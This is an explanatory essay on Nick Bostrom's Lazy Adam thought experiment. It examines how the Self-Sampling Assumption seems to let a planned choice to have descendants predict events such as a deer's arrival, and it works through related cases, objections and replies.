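# Lazy Adam: does the Self-Sampling Assumption let a man summon a deer by planning to have children?

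## Adam's plan and why the Self-Sampling Assumption predicts a deer

Lazy Adam is a thought experiment about probability and self-locating belief, meaning belief about who, where or when one is. In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the first man, Adam, would rather not go hunting. Adam resolves to have a child, and through that child billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer passes his cave. The Self-Sampling Assumption, a rule of reasoning, implies that he should then be almost certain that the deer will come, although wounded deer rarely pass and his plan has no obvious way of attracting one.

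A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. Bayes' theorem tells us how to update a credence on new evidence, starting from the credence held before, called the prior probability. The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The new odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second. Suppose a fair coin toss decided whether an urn holds one ball, numbered 1, or a hundred balls, numbered 1 to 100. Someone draws a ball at random and gets number 1. This result was certain if the urn held one ball and had a 1 in 100 chance if it held a hundred, so the odds in favor of the single ball rise from even to 100 to 1.

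### Observers as random samples

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one had been drawn at random, like a ball from an urn, from a set of observers called one's reference class. Lazy Adam uses the universal reference class, which contains every intelligent observer who has existed or will exist. A person's birth rank is their position in the sequence of all those observers. If the total number of people who ever live is N, SSA gives each of them a 1 in N chance of having any particular birth rank.

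To show why anyone would accept this, Bostrom describes a world that consists of one dungeon with a hundred cells and a prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but cannot see their own cell from outside. Under SSA, each prisoner should be 90% confident that their cell is blue, which most people find natural. Betting also supports this answer, because if every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win. The answer is the same however the prisoners were put in their cells, so long as they cannot work out their location from how it was done.

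The Dungeon supports less than Lazy Adam requires, because the prisoners do not know which cell they occupy, whereas Adam knows that he is one of the first two people. Bostrom addresses this difference with a second case, the Incubator. A machine creates one observer in cell 1 and then tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops, and on heads it creates ninety-nine more observers in cells 2 to 100. On this view, an observer who has not yet seen her cell number should give heads a credence of one half, and should think that she has a 1% chance of being in cell 1 if the coin fell heads. (Bostrom is assuming that her existence does not itself favour heads, which a rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, says it does.) She then steps outside and finds that she is in cell 1. By the same arithmetic as in the urn case, she should now be about 99% confident of tails. Someone could accept the reasoning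 in the Dungeon but reject it here, because she still treats herself as a random sample after learning which observer she is, as Adam will.

He also argues from cosmology. If the universe is large enough, someone makes every possible observation, if only through chance fluctuations. Every theory of such a universe then predicts that someone will see whatever astronomers in fact see. If the theories predicted nothing more, no observation could count against any of them. But cosmologists do test these theories, and SSA explains how they can. It lets them ask what fraction of observers would see a given thing if a theory were true, and treat that fraction as the probability of seeing it themselves.

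The best-known application of SSA is the Doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity is more likely to end early than ordinary evidence suggests. About 60 billion people have lived so far, and a birth rank near 60 billion is a thousand times more probable if there will be 200 billion people in total than if there will be 200 trillion. Someone who initially gives the smaller total a 5% probability should therefore raise it to 98%.

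Bostrom came to Lazy Adam while working on that argument. He presented an early version of the material at a conference on the Doomsday argument in London on 6 November 1998. On 13 April 1999 he announced a short paper to an internet discussion list, in a message quoted in *Re: QTI, SSI* (1999), a post from the following month. He wrote that he had found the paradoxes "about half a year ago" and that they seemed to imply that backwards causation and psychokinesis were feasible. A week later Mallah (1999) was disputing the deer case with him in *Re: Causation, Indexical facts & Self-sampling*. In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom (2000) headed the case "Hunting with willpower", and in correspondence that year he called it "Adam's hunting system". He called it Lazy Adam in the 2001 paper, published in *Synthese*, and retold it in nearly the same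 words in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the ninth chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002).

### From the serpent to the deer

The paper and the book both present a simpler story first, called Serpent's Advice. Adam and Eve know that if they sleep together Eve may conceive, and that a child would mean expulsion from Eden and billions of descendants, who would cover the Earth with misery. A serpent tells them not to worry. If Eve conceives, they will turn out to have been the first two of billions of people, which is extraordinarily improbable, but if she doesn't, they are the first two of only two, which is unsurprising. With a prior probability of one half for pregnancy, Bayes' theorem puts the risk below one in a billion. However much ordinary evidence Eve has about human fertility, it doesn't change this result, because the prior already takes it into account.

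Bostrom writes R for birth rank and N for the total number of observers. He says that the probability of R=2 is 1 if N=2, and less than one in a billion if N is more than 2 billion. These figures are correct if R=2 means being among the first two people, which is certain when only two people ever live and has a chance of 2 in 2 billion, or one in a billion, when 2 billion do. Taken literally, R=2 means being exactly the second person, which has a chance of one half in a world of two people. The conclusion is the same on either reading, because the literal one halves both probabilities and leaves their ratio unchanged.

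Lazy Adam changes what determines whether there will be a child. Adam and Eve are again the only people, and again know for certain that a child would lead to their expulsion and to billions of descendants. This time they have a foolproof way of having a child, perhaps advanced in vitro fertilisation. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve form the firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer limps by their cave. Bostrom writes that Adam can then stay at home and "rationally expect with near certainty" that such a deer will appear.

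For the prediction to follow, Adam must be certain of five things:

- He and Eve are the only observers so far, with nobody on other planets and no God who counts as an observer.
- A child would lead to billions of descendants.
- The method of conception cannot fail.
- He and Eve will carry out their intention.
- If the deer comes, they will never have a child.

Bostrom's first statement of the plan leaves the last of these implicit, since "unless" may mean merely that a child will follow if no deer appears. He later makes it explicit by describing the decision as one to procreate "if and only if no deer walks by".

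The calculation runs as it did for Eve. Bostrom suggests a prior probability of one in ten thousand that a wounded deer will pass on a given morning. Let the human race number 2 billion in all if the deer stays away. Adam's evidence is that he is among the first two people, which is certain if the deer comes and has a chance of one in a billion if it does not. Then:

P(deer | among the first two) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.99999

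Adam starts with odds of roughly 10,000 to 1 against the deer, multiplies the odds for it by a billion, and ends at about 100,000 to 1 in its favour. A deer appearing on a given morning is improbable, but much less so than being one of the first two people out of 2 billion.

The prediction of a deer depends heavily on Adam's certainty that he and Eve will have a child if no deer appears, and that the child will lead to billions of descendants. Suppose the method of conception fails once in a hundred attempts. A morning with no deer and no child is then a hundred times likelier than a morning with a deer, and it explains his early birth rank just as well, so his credence in the deer rises only to about 1%. A chance that he and Eve will lose their nerve has the same effect. Adam might also doubt that a child would lead to billions of descendants. In a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Re: PhD-thesis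 on Observational Selection Effects*, one participant suggested that Eve's early birth rank might more plausibly lead her to expect a planetary catastrophe than to think herself incapable of pregnancy, and the reply was that this depended on her prior probabilities. For example, if Adam allows one chance in a thousand that his line would die out with only ten people ever having lived, early extinction becomes about twice as probable as the deer, and his credence in the deer is only one third.

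His belief that he and Eve are alone matters just as much. If 2 billion other observers existed elsewhere whatever he did, the descendants who followed a deerless morning would only double the total population, and his evidence would favour the deer by a factor of two instead of a billion. The requirement that a deer should mean no child need not hold so strictly. SSA would not predict a deer for a couple sure to have children eventually in any case, but even a 1% chance that they would stay childless after the deer came would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

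Bostrom concedes that no one could realistically be as sure as Adam has to be. Even with a message from God on all these points, Adam might still wonder whether he was dreaming. But Bostrom suspects that realistic numbers would only make the oddity harder to see, and the examples above support him. A credence of one third in the deer is still more than three thousand times Adam's initial credence.

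### Morning after morning

One deer would look like luck, so Bostrom has Adam repeat the procedure, with deer appearing on the mornings when he forms the intention and not on the others. Each further deer makes the whole run less probable in advance, and only a larger threatened population can make up for that. The odds that deer will come on all K mornings in the plan are roughly pᴷ × N/2, where p is the prior probability of a deer on one morning and N is the size of the human race if a deer fails to come on even one of them. This assumes that the mornings are independent.

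| Mornings in the plan | Odds of a deer every time, if failure means 2 billion people | Size of human race at which the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 to 1 in favour | 20,000 |
| 2 | 10 to 1 in favour | 200 million |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 against | 2 trillion |
| 10 | 10³¹ to 1 against | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

With the billions of descendants in the original story, then, the plan works for two mornings but not for three. Bostrom says that for two mornings Adam would have to intend at least on the order of ten million offspring, which looks too low. With ten million people, the odds are still 20 to 1 against a deer on both mornings, and they become even only at 200 million. His figure for ten mornings, 10⁴⁰, is of the right order.

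A longer plan also makes Adam less confident that a deer will come on the first morning. If he will stay childless for good once a single deer has come, the odds that it will come are 100,000 to 1 in favor. If he has committed to having a child unless a deer comes on each of two mornings, the odds for the first morning drop to about 10 to 1, because one deer is no longer enough to keep the human race at two people. If the first deer comes, he is back in the position of the one-morning plan, and the odds of a second deer are 100,000 to 1. For Adam to expect a long series of deer from the outset, the population that would result from his having a child has to be ten thousand times larger for each morning he adds.

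### Psychokinesis and the past

Each version of the story resembles a different paranormal power. In Serpent's Advice, Eve seems to have precognition, since she knows far more about whether she will conceive than her evidence about the body should allow. Lazy Adam looks like psychokinesis, the movement of distant things by will. If deer keep arriving on exactly the mornings when Adam has formed his intention, he will be tempted to think he has magical powers, though Bostrom denies that Adam causes anything.

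Bostrom raises backward causation only in a third case, Eve's Card Trick. Adam shuffles a deck of cards one morning. Later that morning Eve, who has had no contact with the cards, chooses the queen of spades as the card she wants to have been on top, and the couple firmly intend to have a child unless it is. They can then be virtually certain of finding the queen on top. With a prior probability of 1 in 52 and a population of 2 billion if they have a child, the odds are almost 20 million to 1. Since the shuffle fixed the order of the cards before Eve chose, her choice appears to have affected the past.

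The deer case also seems to involve the past, though less visibly. For a wounded deer to limp past the cave within the hour, it must already be wounded and nearby. When Adam raises his credence that such a deer will arrive, he must also raise his credence in those earlier facts. Bostrom (2000) made a related point about physical chances in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, a reply to Mallah. The chance of a deer appearing varies from day to day with where the deer are, and forming his intention gives Adam reason to think that today's chance is high.

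In the message's example, a wounded deer in the neighbourhood has a 78% chance of passing the cave, and Adam begins with a credence of only 0.1% that there is one. If a deer can pass only if it is already nearby, and a morning without a deer again leads to 2 billion people, then once Adam has made his plan he should be more than 99.999% confident that a wounded deer is in the neighbourhood. That deer would have been injured before he and Eve decided on the plan, just as Adam had shuffled the deck before Eve picked her card.

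## Why Bostrom says Adam does not cause the deer to come

Bostrom accepts the calculation but denies that it gives Adam any power over deer. For the sake of argument, he grants a premise he finds doubtful, that a long enough run of deer on the right mornings would mean Adam had paranormal powers. He then argues that even if SSA is right, the deer would not have kept arriving.

The calculation shows only that Adam has reason to expect a coincidence between his plan and the deer's arrival. He could reason correctly from his evidence and still be wrong.

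### An observer outside the reference class

Bostrom imagines an intelligent observer who considers Adam's situation but does not belong to the reference class. Bostrom wonders whether such an observer is possible, since the reference class is universal. She knows all the non-indexical facts that Adam knows, meaning the facts one can state without saying who, where or when one is. These include that he is the first man, that he has made his plan, and what will follow if no deer comes. Her credence that a deer will come that morning is 1 in 10,000, the same as Adam's prior.

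Adam's early birth rank doesn't affect her credence because every human race has two first members, however large it grows. She would expect to find an Adam at the beginning whether he was going to have billions of descendants or none. SSA makes "I am one of the first two" surprising, but only Adam can say that.

The story allows for the deer to appear or not, so we can't tell from it whether Adam or the observer makes the better prediction. But if deer behave as they usually do, a wounded deer would appear in about one in ten thousand possible mornings, and Adam would be wrong in all the others.

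### What would have happened

Bostrom wants to reach the stronger, common-sense conclusion that if the first man had really tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come. He admits that SSA would be in trouble if it forced us to give up this conclusion. The claim is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, and he assesses it with a simplified version of a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. We take all the possible worlds in which Adam forms the plan and pick the one most like the actual world. It has to match the actual world in its laws of nature and in its history up to the moment of the plan, but we ignore differences that concern only later times.

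Suppose that Adam and Eve really existed, could have had a child whenever they liked, and never made the plan. On a typical morning there was no wounded deer near the cave. A world in which Adam makes the plan and no deer comes can have every animal exactly where it was in the actual world. For a deer to come, one must already have been wounded and nearby. No law we know of lets intentions steer distant animals, and a run of deer long enough to convince us of psychokinesis would need laws that did. The world without the deer is therefore closer to the actual world in both its facts and its laws, so if Adam had formed the plan, no deer would have come.

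Bostrom thinks the comparison of laws may be more decisive. That is plausible for a long series of mornings, but a single deer's arrival breaks no law of nature, so for the one-morning plan the argument depends on where the deer already were. The argument also allows a deer to come by luck, since on about one morning in ten thousand a wounded deer was on its way and would have come with or without the plan.

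Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, replaces the deer with a digit of pi, which nobody can influence. Adam and Eve know pi to two decimal places and can now calculate it to five. They resolve to have a child unless the fifth decimal is 7. If they start by treating all ten digits as equally likely, and having a child again leads to 2 billion people, SSA gives odds of more than 100 million to 1 in favour of 7. The digit is in fact 9. Pereira thinks this case is even worse for SSA than the deer. But it also supports Bostrom's narrower claim that Adam does not cause the deer to come, because Adam's expectation is just as strong when he can't be causing anything.

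### Why Adam cannot borrow our conclusion

In the 2001 paper, Bostrom argues that Adam could follow all this reasoning and still have no grounds to conclude that no deer will come, because Adam knows nothing about the future that would show him the plan will fail. In the book, Bostrom adds that we can tell that the plan fails, since many people were born after Adam, including us.

There still seems to be a contradiction in what Adam believes before he decides. Let E mean that Adam forms the plan, and C that a deer then comes. Bostrom lists three things that Adam apparently knows, at least with high probability:

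- (1) If E, then C.
- (2) If not E, then not C.
- (3) If not E, then C would not have happened even if E had.

So a deer will come if Adam makes the plan, and yet, if he doesn't make it, it is true that no deer would have come if he had. Bostrom thinks that (1) and (3) seem to conflict only because (3) is ambiguous about whose information it relies on. The first two statements describe Adam's conditional credences, meaning his credence in one thing on the supposition that another is true:

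P_Adam(C | E) ≈ 1

P_Adam(not C | not E) ≈ 1

If (3) described Adam's credence too, it would say that P_Adam(not C | E) ≈ 1, which contradicts (1). But we arrived at (3) with information that Adam lacks. We have never seen deer respond to people's intentions, and we know that we are not among the first two people. On Bostrom's reading, then, (3) describes our credence:

P_We(not C | E) ≈ 1

This is compatible with (1), since people with different information can have different credences. Adam can even work out what ours would be, which is the fourth proposition:

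(4) P_Adam("P_We(not C | E) ≈ 1") ≈ 1

People should normally defer to someone who knows everything they know and more. So if Adam knows that we are better informed and expect no deer, it seems he should expect none either. Bostrom answers that Adam doesn't know that we exist. He knows only what we would believe if we existed, and he has no more reason to adopt the beliefs of these hypothetical people than those of any others.

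In a footnote, Bostrom works out what would follow if Adam did know that we exist. We exist only if Adam had a child, and under the plan he has a child only if no deer comes. Given the plan, his credence that a deer will come would then be zero. Adam therefore can't defer to us without first assuming that no deer will come.

A simpler way to reconcile (1) and (3) doesn't mention us and lets Adam accept both on his own evidence. Philosophers distinguish "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", which is true, from "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have", which is probably false. Proposition (1) is like the first statement, since it concerns what to believe on learning that Adam has made the plan. Proposition (3) is like the second, since it is a counterfactual about a morning when he has not made the plan. On such a morning there is probably no wounded deer nearby,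 and making the plan would not have put one there.

### The barometer

When Adam makes up his mind, he learns only what he has decided. If that is enough to change whether he should expect a deer, his decision seems to affect whether one comes. Bostrom replies that one thing can be evidence for another without causing it. A falling barometer is good evidence of coming rain, but it doesn't cause the rain.

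The comparison establishes the general point, but low air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the rain, while nothing in the story causes both Adam's plan and the deer. If someone pushes the needle down by hand, its position is no longer evidence of rain. Adam, however, can form his intention whenever he likes, and under SSA he should still expect the deer. To many people, an outcome that follows whenever someone chooses to act looks like an effect of the action.

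A better answer to the worry is that although Adam learns only his decision, he already knew his birth rank. Without that knowledge, his decision would give him no evidence about the deer, which is why the outside observer's credence stays at 1 in 10,000.

Selection effects often produce correlations between things that do not cause each other. Suppose that musical and sporting talent are unrelated in the population, and a college admits only people who have at least one of them. Every student without musical talent is good at sport, but giving up music would not make a student better at sport. Adam's plan and the deer are also causally unrelated, but together they determine how many people will ever live. Under SSA, his early birth rank is strong evidence that this number is small, so he can almost rule out making the plan and no deer coming, which would lead to many people.

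This also explains why Bostrom doesn't count the correlation as causal. He thinks causation should be objective, so a counterfactual definition of it should leave out indexical facts such as "I am one of the first two people", and without those facts the correlation disappears.

If causation depends on the agent's point of view, it is harder to deny that Adam causes the deer to come. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses decisions made by people who already know something about the consequences of their choice. He reports that the philosopher Huw Price thinks such cases should push defenders of causal decision theory towards this subjectivist theory of causation. Adam's birth rank is not foreknowledge, but like foreknowledge, it gives him evidence about an outcome without acting through the outcome's causes.

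### UN++

Adam's story is set in the distant past, so we can check his prediction against later history. Bostrom therefore describes a case in which we might take Adam's place. In the year 2100, an all-powerful and extremely stable world government called UN++ learns that a series of gamma-ray bursts, violent flashes of radiation from space, may soon damage human settlements without destroying them. Astronomers give each burst a 90% chance of happening. UN++ lists the bursts and resolves that, for each one that occurs, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by m. If m is large enough for the length of the list, SSA implies that UN++ can be confident that none of the bursts will happen.

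For example, suppose there are ten independent bursts, and each one that occurs multiplies the total population by 1,000. On the astronomers' figures, the chance that none occurs is 1 in 10 billion. Under SSA, this chance rises to about 91% once the plan is in force.

Bostrom again assumes that a long enough run of bursts failing to occur would amount to paranormal causation, though he doubts that a real government could manage a list that long. An opponent can then argue that we can already set up UN++, and that doing so would give us control over gamma-ray bursts, so we must already have that control. The opponent would conclude that SSA must be false, because this is absurd.

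Let A mean that we create UN++ and have it adopt the plan, and let C now mean that the listed bursts fail to happen. Bostrom accepts two premises:

- (5) We have good reason to believe that, if we do A, we will have brought about C.
- (6) We have good reason to believe that we are able to do A.

He denies that they establish this conclusion:

- (7) We have good reason to believe that we are able to bring about C.

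The reason is that (5) and (6) are both compatible with another proposition:

- (8) If we don't do A, it is false that C would have occurred if we had done it.

Doing A would be strong evidence that we have power over gamma-ray bursts, but merely being able to do A is no evidence of it. Bostrom says that we have excellent grounds for thinking we won't do A, so we can still be almost certain that we lack the power. He warns against confusing the conditional probability P(C | A), which is high because it takes our birth rank into account, with the counterfactual that C would have happened if A had.

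Proposition (8) has the same form as (3), but in UN++ nobody from a later time can supply the missing information. This makes UN++ a better test of Bostrom's view than Lazy Adam. His view passes this test, but only because (8) is a genuine counterfactual. His earlier reading of (3), as a report of what later people believe, would not have worked for (8).

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, is less worried about causation. He was answering the physicist Ken Olum, who had used cases like UN++ to argue for adding the Self-Indication Assumption to SSA. Ćirković says that even if UN++ involves backward causation, it does not lead to the usual contradiction, the bilking paradox, in which someone waits for the earlier event and then prevents the later event that was supposed to cause it. He argues that this can't happen with UN++, because nothing we infer from the number of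 future people removes anything they need to exist. Someone might try to cancel the colonies after a burst, but if UN++ had seriously expected that, its plan would not have been firm, and SSA would not have predicted that the bursts would fail.

Bostrom concedes that if we knew for certain that UN++ existed, would carry out the plan, and could create enough people in our reference class, under SSA we should expect the bursts not to happen. With a large enough m, this would outweigh any confidence in current physics short of complete certainty.

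But he adds that SSA makes it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be in that position. If the plan is ever in force, either a series of strange coincidences will follow or we will turn out to be among the very first of an enormous number of people. Both are extremely improbable, so it must also be extremely improbable that the plan will ever be in force. In the example with ten bursts, taking our birth rank into account divides the odds that UN++ will ever adopt the plan by about 9 billion. Ćirković suggests in a footnote that SSA might imply some kind of "doomsday" that would stop such a government from forming.

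Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, finds it strange that what people expect themselves to do should depend on the later consequences of their actions. He also notes that we can still ask what someone ought to believe in an unlikely situation. The plan's improbability gives us a reason not to expect strange coincidences in our own future, but a government that has already adopted the plan cannot use that reason.

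### Would it be rational to adopt the plan?

Bostrom doesn't think the answer can count for or against SSA, because SSA's supporters will accept whatever it implies and its critics may not. Under non-causal decision theories, an agent judges an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs it. Gamma-ray bursts are less probable given the plan, so under these theories UN++ should adopt the plan if the bursts are bad enough.

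Under causal decision theory, an agent instead considers what an act would bring about. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, notes that the theory's earliest versions used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation. If failed bursts would not involve paranormal causation, the bursts would do the same thing with or without the plan, so adopting it is pointless.

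The decision is harder if failed bursts would mean that UN++ has paranormal powers. It should adopt the plan only if it has those powers, but its best evidence about them is what it is going to decide. If it expects to adopt the plan, it should adopt it, because it has reason to think the plan will work, and if it expects to reject the plan, it should reject it, because it has reason to think the plan would fail. Bostrom calls this a "somewhat degenerate decision problem", in which UN++ should do whatever it first guesses it will do. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden use the term Decision Dependence for the general feature that what you ought to do can depend on what you believe you will do.

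However, the initial guess need not be arbitrary. Suppose that preventing the bursts is worth a hundred times what the plan costs. UN++ should then adopt the plan if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that it will do so. But under SSA, its birth rank makes adoption extremely improbable. In the ten-burst example, an initial probability of 50% falls to about 1 in 9 billion. A government that follows both SSA and causal decision theory should therefore reject the plan unless the benefit is billions of times greater than the cost.

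Bostrom compares this with the Meta-Newcomb problem, in which a decision undermines itself. You can take box B alone or take both boxes. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1 million or nothing. A reliable Predictor puts the million in B only if you take B alone, but he may act either before you choose, based on a prediction, or after seeing your choice. A second reliable predictor tells you that either you will take both boxes and the Predictor will act afterwards, or you will take only B and he has already acted. If you expect to take both, your choice will determine what is in B, so you should take B alone. But then, if you expect to take B alone, its contents are already fixed, so you should take both. A causal decision theorist can keep switching between the two choices forever, whereas UN++ can settle on either.

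UN++ could also have a reason to adopt the plan without expecting it to prevent any bursts. In *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong describes a decision theory that doesn't use the probabilities that SSA and the Self-Indication Assumption supply. Under this theory, average utilitarians, who want to maximize average happiness, behave roughly as if they accepted SSA. If a burst hurt the existing population, creating a vast number of reasonably happy people would bring the average back up. A government with these values could adopt the plan for that reason and still give each burst a 90% chance.

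## Is Adam's expectation reasonable?

Even if Adam has no power over deer, SSA implies that he should be about 99.999% confident that one will come. Anyone who knows how deer behave would expect him to be disappointed. SSA looks like a bad rule here because it makes him nearly certain of an event that will almost certainly not happen.

### Whom the rule misleads

Bostrom replies that any rule of probabilistic reasoning will mislead some people in unusual enough circumstances. In the Dungeon, the ten prisoners in red cells lose their bets on blue, but they are just unlucky. If all the prisoners guessed at random instead, only half would win. He thinks we should judge SSA by how it serves people in normal positions as well as exceptional ones, and Adam's position as one of the first two humans is very exceptional.

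The Dungeon is a weaker precedent than it looks. All hundred prisoners have the same evidence, and ninety of them are right. The people who share Adam's evidence are the first couples in other possible histories, and most of them are wrong to expect a deer. Of ten billion possible histories in which Adam makes his plan, a deer comes in about a million.

SSA does much better if we instead pick one person at random from each history. In the million histories with a deer, that person is always Adam or Eve. In the other histories, which have 2 billion people each, the person picked is Adam or Eve only about ten times in all. So when the person picked is Adam or Eve, a deer almost always comes. Whether Adam is an unlucky exception depends on whether he should think of himself as the person picked, which is the point in dispute. The defence therefore shows that SSA is consistent but gives a doubter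 no reason to accept it. Bostrom himself says that the overall effect of everyone using SSA is harder to assess here than in the Dungeon, and probably as hard to settle as the Doomsday argument.

Bostrom also does not claim that the defence makes Adam's expectation plausible. He calls the advice to Adam and Eve "deeply counterintuitive", and in the book he gives such results as his reason for seeking a more general theory. He adds that he has no further argument against someone who can accept these results. Mallah (2000), in *PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, quotes a message in which Bostrom says he believed for a while that he would follow the advice in Adam's place, but that it "seemed crazy" when he pictured the situation vividly.

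Adelstein, in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, agrees that a good theory of probability can mislead people, but objects that Adam's credence is unreasonable whether or not the deer comes. Similarly, suppose a theory implied that anyone who felt lucky should be 90% confident that a coin would land heads. The theory would be wrong even about the people whose coins did land heads, because feeling lucky is no reason for that credence.

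Adelstein adds that, by the same reasoning, people today would have a very reliable form of birth control if they could guarantee that a pregnancy would lead to a very long future for civilisation. If a pregnancy would raise the total number of humans from 200 billion to 200 trillion, the figures used in the Doomsday argument, SSA divides a couple's odds of conceiving by a thousand.

The comparison with the lucky coin assumes that Adam's birth rank is as irrelevant to the deer as a mood is to a coin. Supporters of SSA deny this, including Jacques Mallah, a physicist who argued with Bostrom about the case by email. Mallah held that if Adam really knew he was alone, and knew that a deer would mean no descendants, he should expect the deer, because only that hypothesis predicts his situation. He attributed the apparent paradox to faulty intuition about an atypical case. In a later message, *PhD-thesis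 on Observational Selection Effects*, Mallah (2000) called the shift in Adam's credence "a feature and not a flaw".

A later variant of the case makes this position harder to hold. You are the only person in existence, and a boulder is rolling towards a puppy that you cannot reach. A button beside you would create a trillion people, and you firmly commit to pressing it unless the boulder swerves. Even if you first gave a swerve a one-in-a-million chance, under SSA the odds are now about a million to one that the puppy will live.

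The variant has the same structure as Lazy Adam but removes a distraction. Deer wander about unseen, so Adam can suppose that one happened to be close by, whereas you can see the boulder and where it is heading. If a reliable predictor had promised to shield the puppy if you made the commitment, you would have a good reason to expect it to live, but here all you have to go on is the number of people who will exist if it dies.

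### Quantum Joe and known chances

Olum, the physicist who wanted to add the Self-Indication Assumption to SSA, appealed to the principle that the chance of an event should not depend on its consequences. Ćirković answers that this confuses two kinds of probability. One is objective chance, the physical probability of an event regardless of what anyone believes. The other is the observer's credence, and SSA changes only that. He also warns that our intuitions about time and causation are unreliable.

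Adelstein replies that the intuition was about credences all along. We may believe in an improbable past event because it explains something we observe. Alexander the Great's existence was improbable in advance, but it makes the historical record much more likely. Adelstein argues that future events cannot make evidence we already have more likely, so our credence in them should not depend on what they would lead to.

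Taken literally, this argument would also rule out expecting rain when a barometer has fallen, which is reasonable because barometers fall more often when rain is coming. A supporter of SSA could likewise say that Adam's birth rank is evidence that a wounded deer is already nearby. To rule out this reply, we need a case in which the chance of the outcome is known exactly and no hidden fact could raise it.

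Bostrom gives an example in Quantum Joe. Joe, an amateur scientist, has discovered that he is the only observer so far. He builds a quantum device that will produce one digit, each with a one in ten chance. He connects it to a machine that will create ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. A zero will destroy the machine, and Joe lacks the materials to reproduce any other way, so he will have been the only observer ever. He knows that quantum physics gives the correct chances.

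If the digit is zero, Joe is certain to be the first observer. If it is anything else, there will be 10,001 observers, and SSA gives him a 1 in 10,001 chance of being the first. Then:

P(zero | first observer) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/10,001) ≈ 0.999

So Joe should be 99.9% confident of an outcome that he knows has a chance of 10%.

Adam's expectation seems to violate David Lewis's Principal Principle. Roughly, if you know that an event has an x% chance, your credence in it should also be x%, unless you have "inadmissible" evidence. Bostrom (2000), in *PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, gives an everyday example of such evidence. You toss a fair coin and glimpse it after it lands. It looked like tails, so your credence in tails may be 95%, although you know that the chance was 50%.

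In the paper and the book, Bostrom uses a later version called the new Principal Principle:

P(B | HT) = Ch(B | T)

Here B is the event, H is the complete history of the world up to the present, and T is the complete theory of chance. P is a reasonable person's credence, and Ch is the present objective chance. The new version deals with possible futures that have some chance of happening but would make T false. Joe knows everything in H and T that bears on his device, so the principle seems to require a credence of about one in ten.

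Bostrom answers that Joe also has inadmissible evidence, his birth rank. On Lewis's analysis, chances summarise patterns among the particular facts of the world. These facts do not include indexical information such as "I am the first observer", because chances are supposed to be objective. Since the chance of a zero leaves out Joe's birth rank, his credence may have to differ from that chance once he takes his rank into account. He can therefore accept both SSA and the Principal Principle.

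This makes the two principles compatible, but Joe's evidence is very unlike a glimpse of a coin. The glimpse comes after the coin has landed, whereas Joe knows his birth rank before the device has produced anything. The complete history H already includes the fact that there has been exactly one observer. It omits only that Joe is that observer, which hardly seems like evidence about a quantum device. It becomes evidence only if he reasons that he might have been one of the clones, and so treats himself as a random sample from people who may never exist. Someone who rejects that step can keep the credence of one in ten and doesn't need the exception. Joe's case is the hardest of Bostrom's for a defender of SSA, because the chance is known and the defender has nothing else to appeal to.

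### Many worlds and other Adams

Bostrom stipulates that Joe knows the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is false. On that interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs on some branch of reality, so some branches would have a zero and some would have clones. Mallah argued that the same interpretation would remove the deer puzzle.

In the exchange that Mallah quotes, Bostrom imagines a trillion planets, each with its own Adam and Eve carrying out the plan. A deer comes on one planet in ten thousand. Bostrom concedes that an Adam who knows this should not expect a deer. The number of observers in the whole world is the same whichever planet he is on, so his early position is no longer evidence for a small population. He is uncertain only about which of the trillion Adams he is, and one in ten thousand of them sees a deer.

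Mallah thought that on many-worlds, the branches play the same role as the planets. Some branches contain a deer and others do not, and Adam has no reason to think that the laws of nature make the weights of the branches depend on his plans. In other branches, the weather would be different, the Earth would have two moons, or the first man would be called Jack.

Bostrom accepted part of this in 1999, but he doubted that SSA and many-worlds were compatible. Mallah (1999) quotes him in *Causation, Indexical facts & Self-sampling* as saying that an outcome with a probability of two thirds would need twice as many Adams observing it as not. Simply splitting Adam at every measurement would put nearly all Adams close to the end of the universe. Infinitely many worlds would avoid this, but then each outcome would have infinitely many Adams, and SSA has no obvious way to compare them. Mallah answered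 that one could weight the observers instead of counting them, or take ratios of infinite quantities as limits.

By the following year Bostrom was weighting observers by their branches too, and he thought the puzzle remained. If Adam knows exactly how much weight the deer branches have, he learns nothing new from his birth rank. But if he is unsure whether that weight is high or low, SSA favours the hypothesis that it is high, because more of the total weight then falls on people in his position.

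Mallah tried to close this gap with a record of past mornings. Suppose that Adam has watched for ten years, or 3,652 days, and has seen a deer on about 37 of them. If he began with no opinion about how often deer come, he should now be confident that the daily probability is close to 1%. Mallah argued that Adam can't then treat today as a day he knows nothing about. Bostrom agreed that 1% was the right prior, but in his reply of October 2000 he denied that it had to be Adam's final credence, even if many-worlds were certainly true. He suggested that at the beginning of the world the branches would not yet have spread into a general "deer-fog", and the chance of a deer would depend on where the animals started out.

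If there is only one world, the ten-year record barely matters. It sets the prior odds at about 99 to 1 against the deer, but SSA then multiplies the odds in favour by a billion. Deer would have to have appeared far less often than on 37 days in 3,652 for the record to outweigh that factor.

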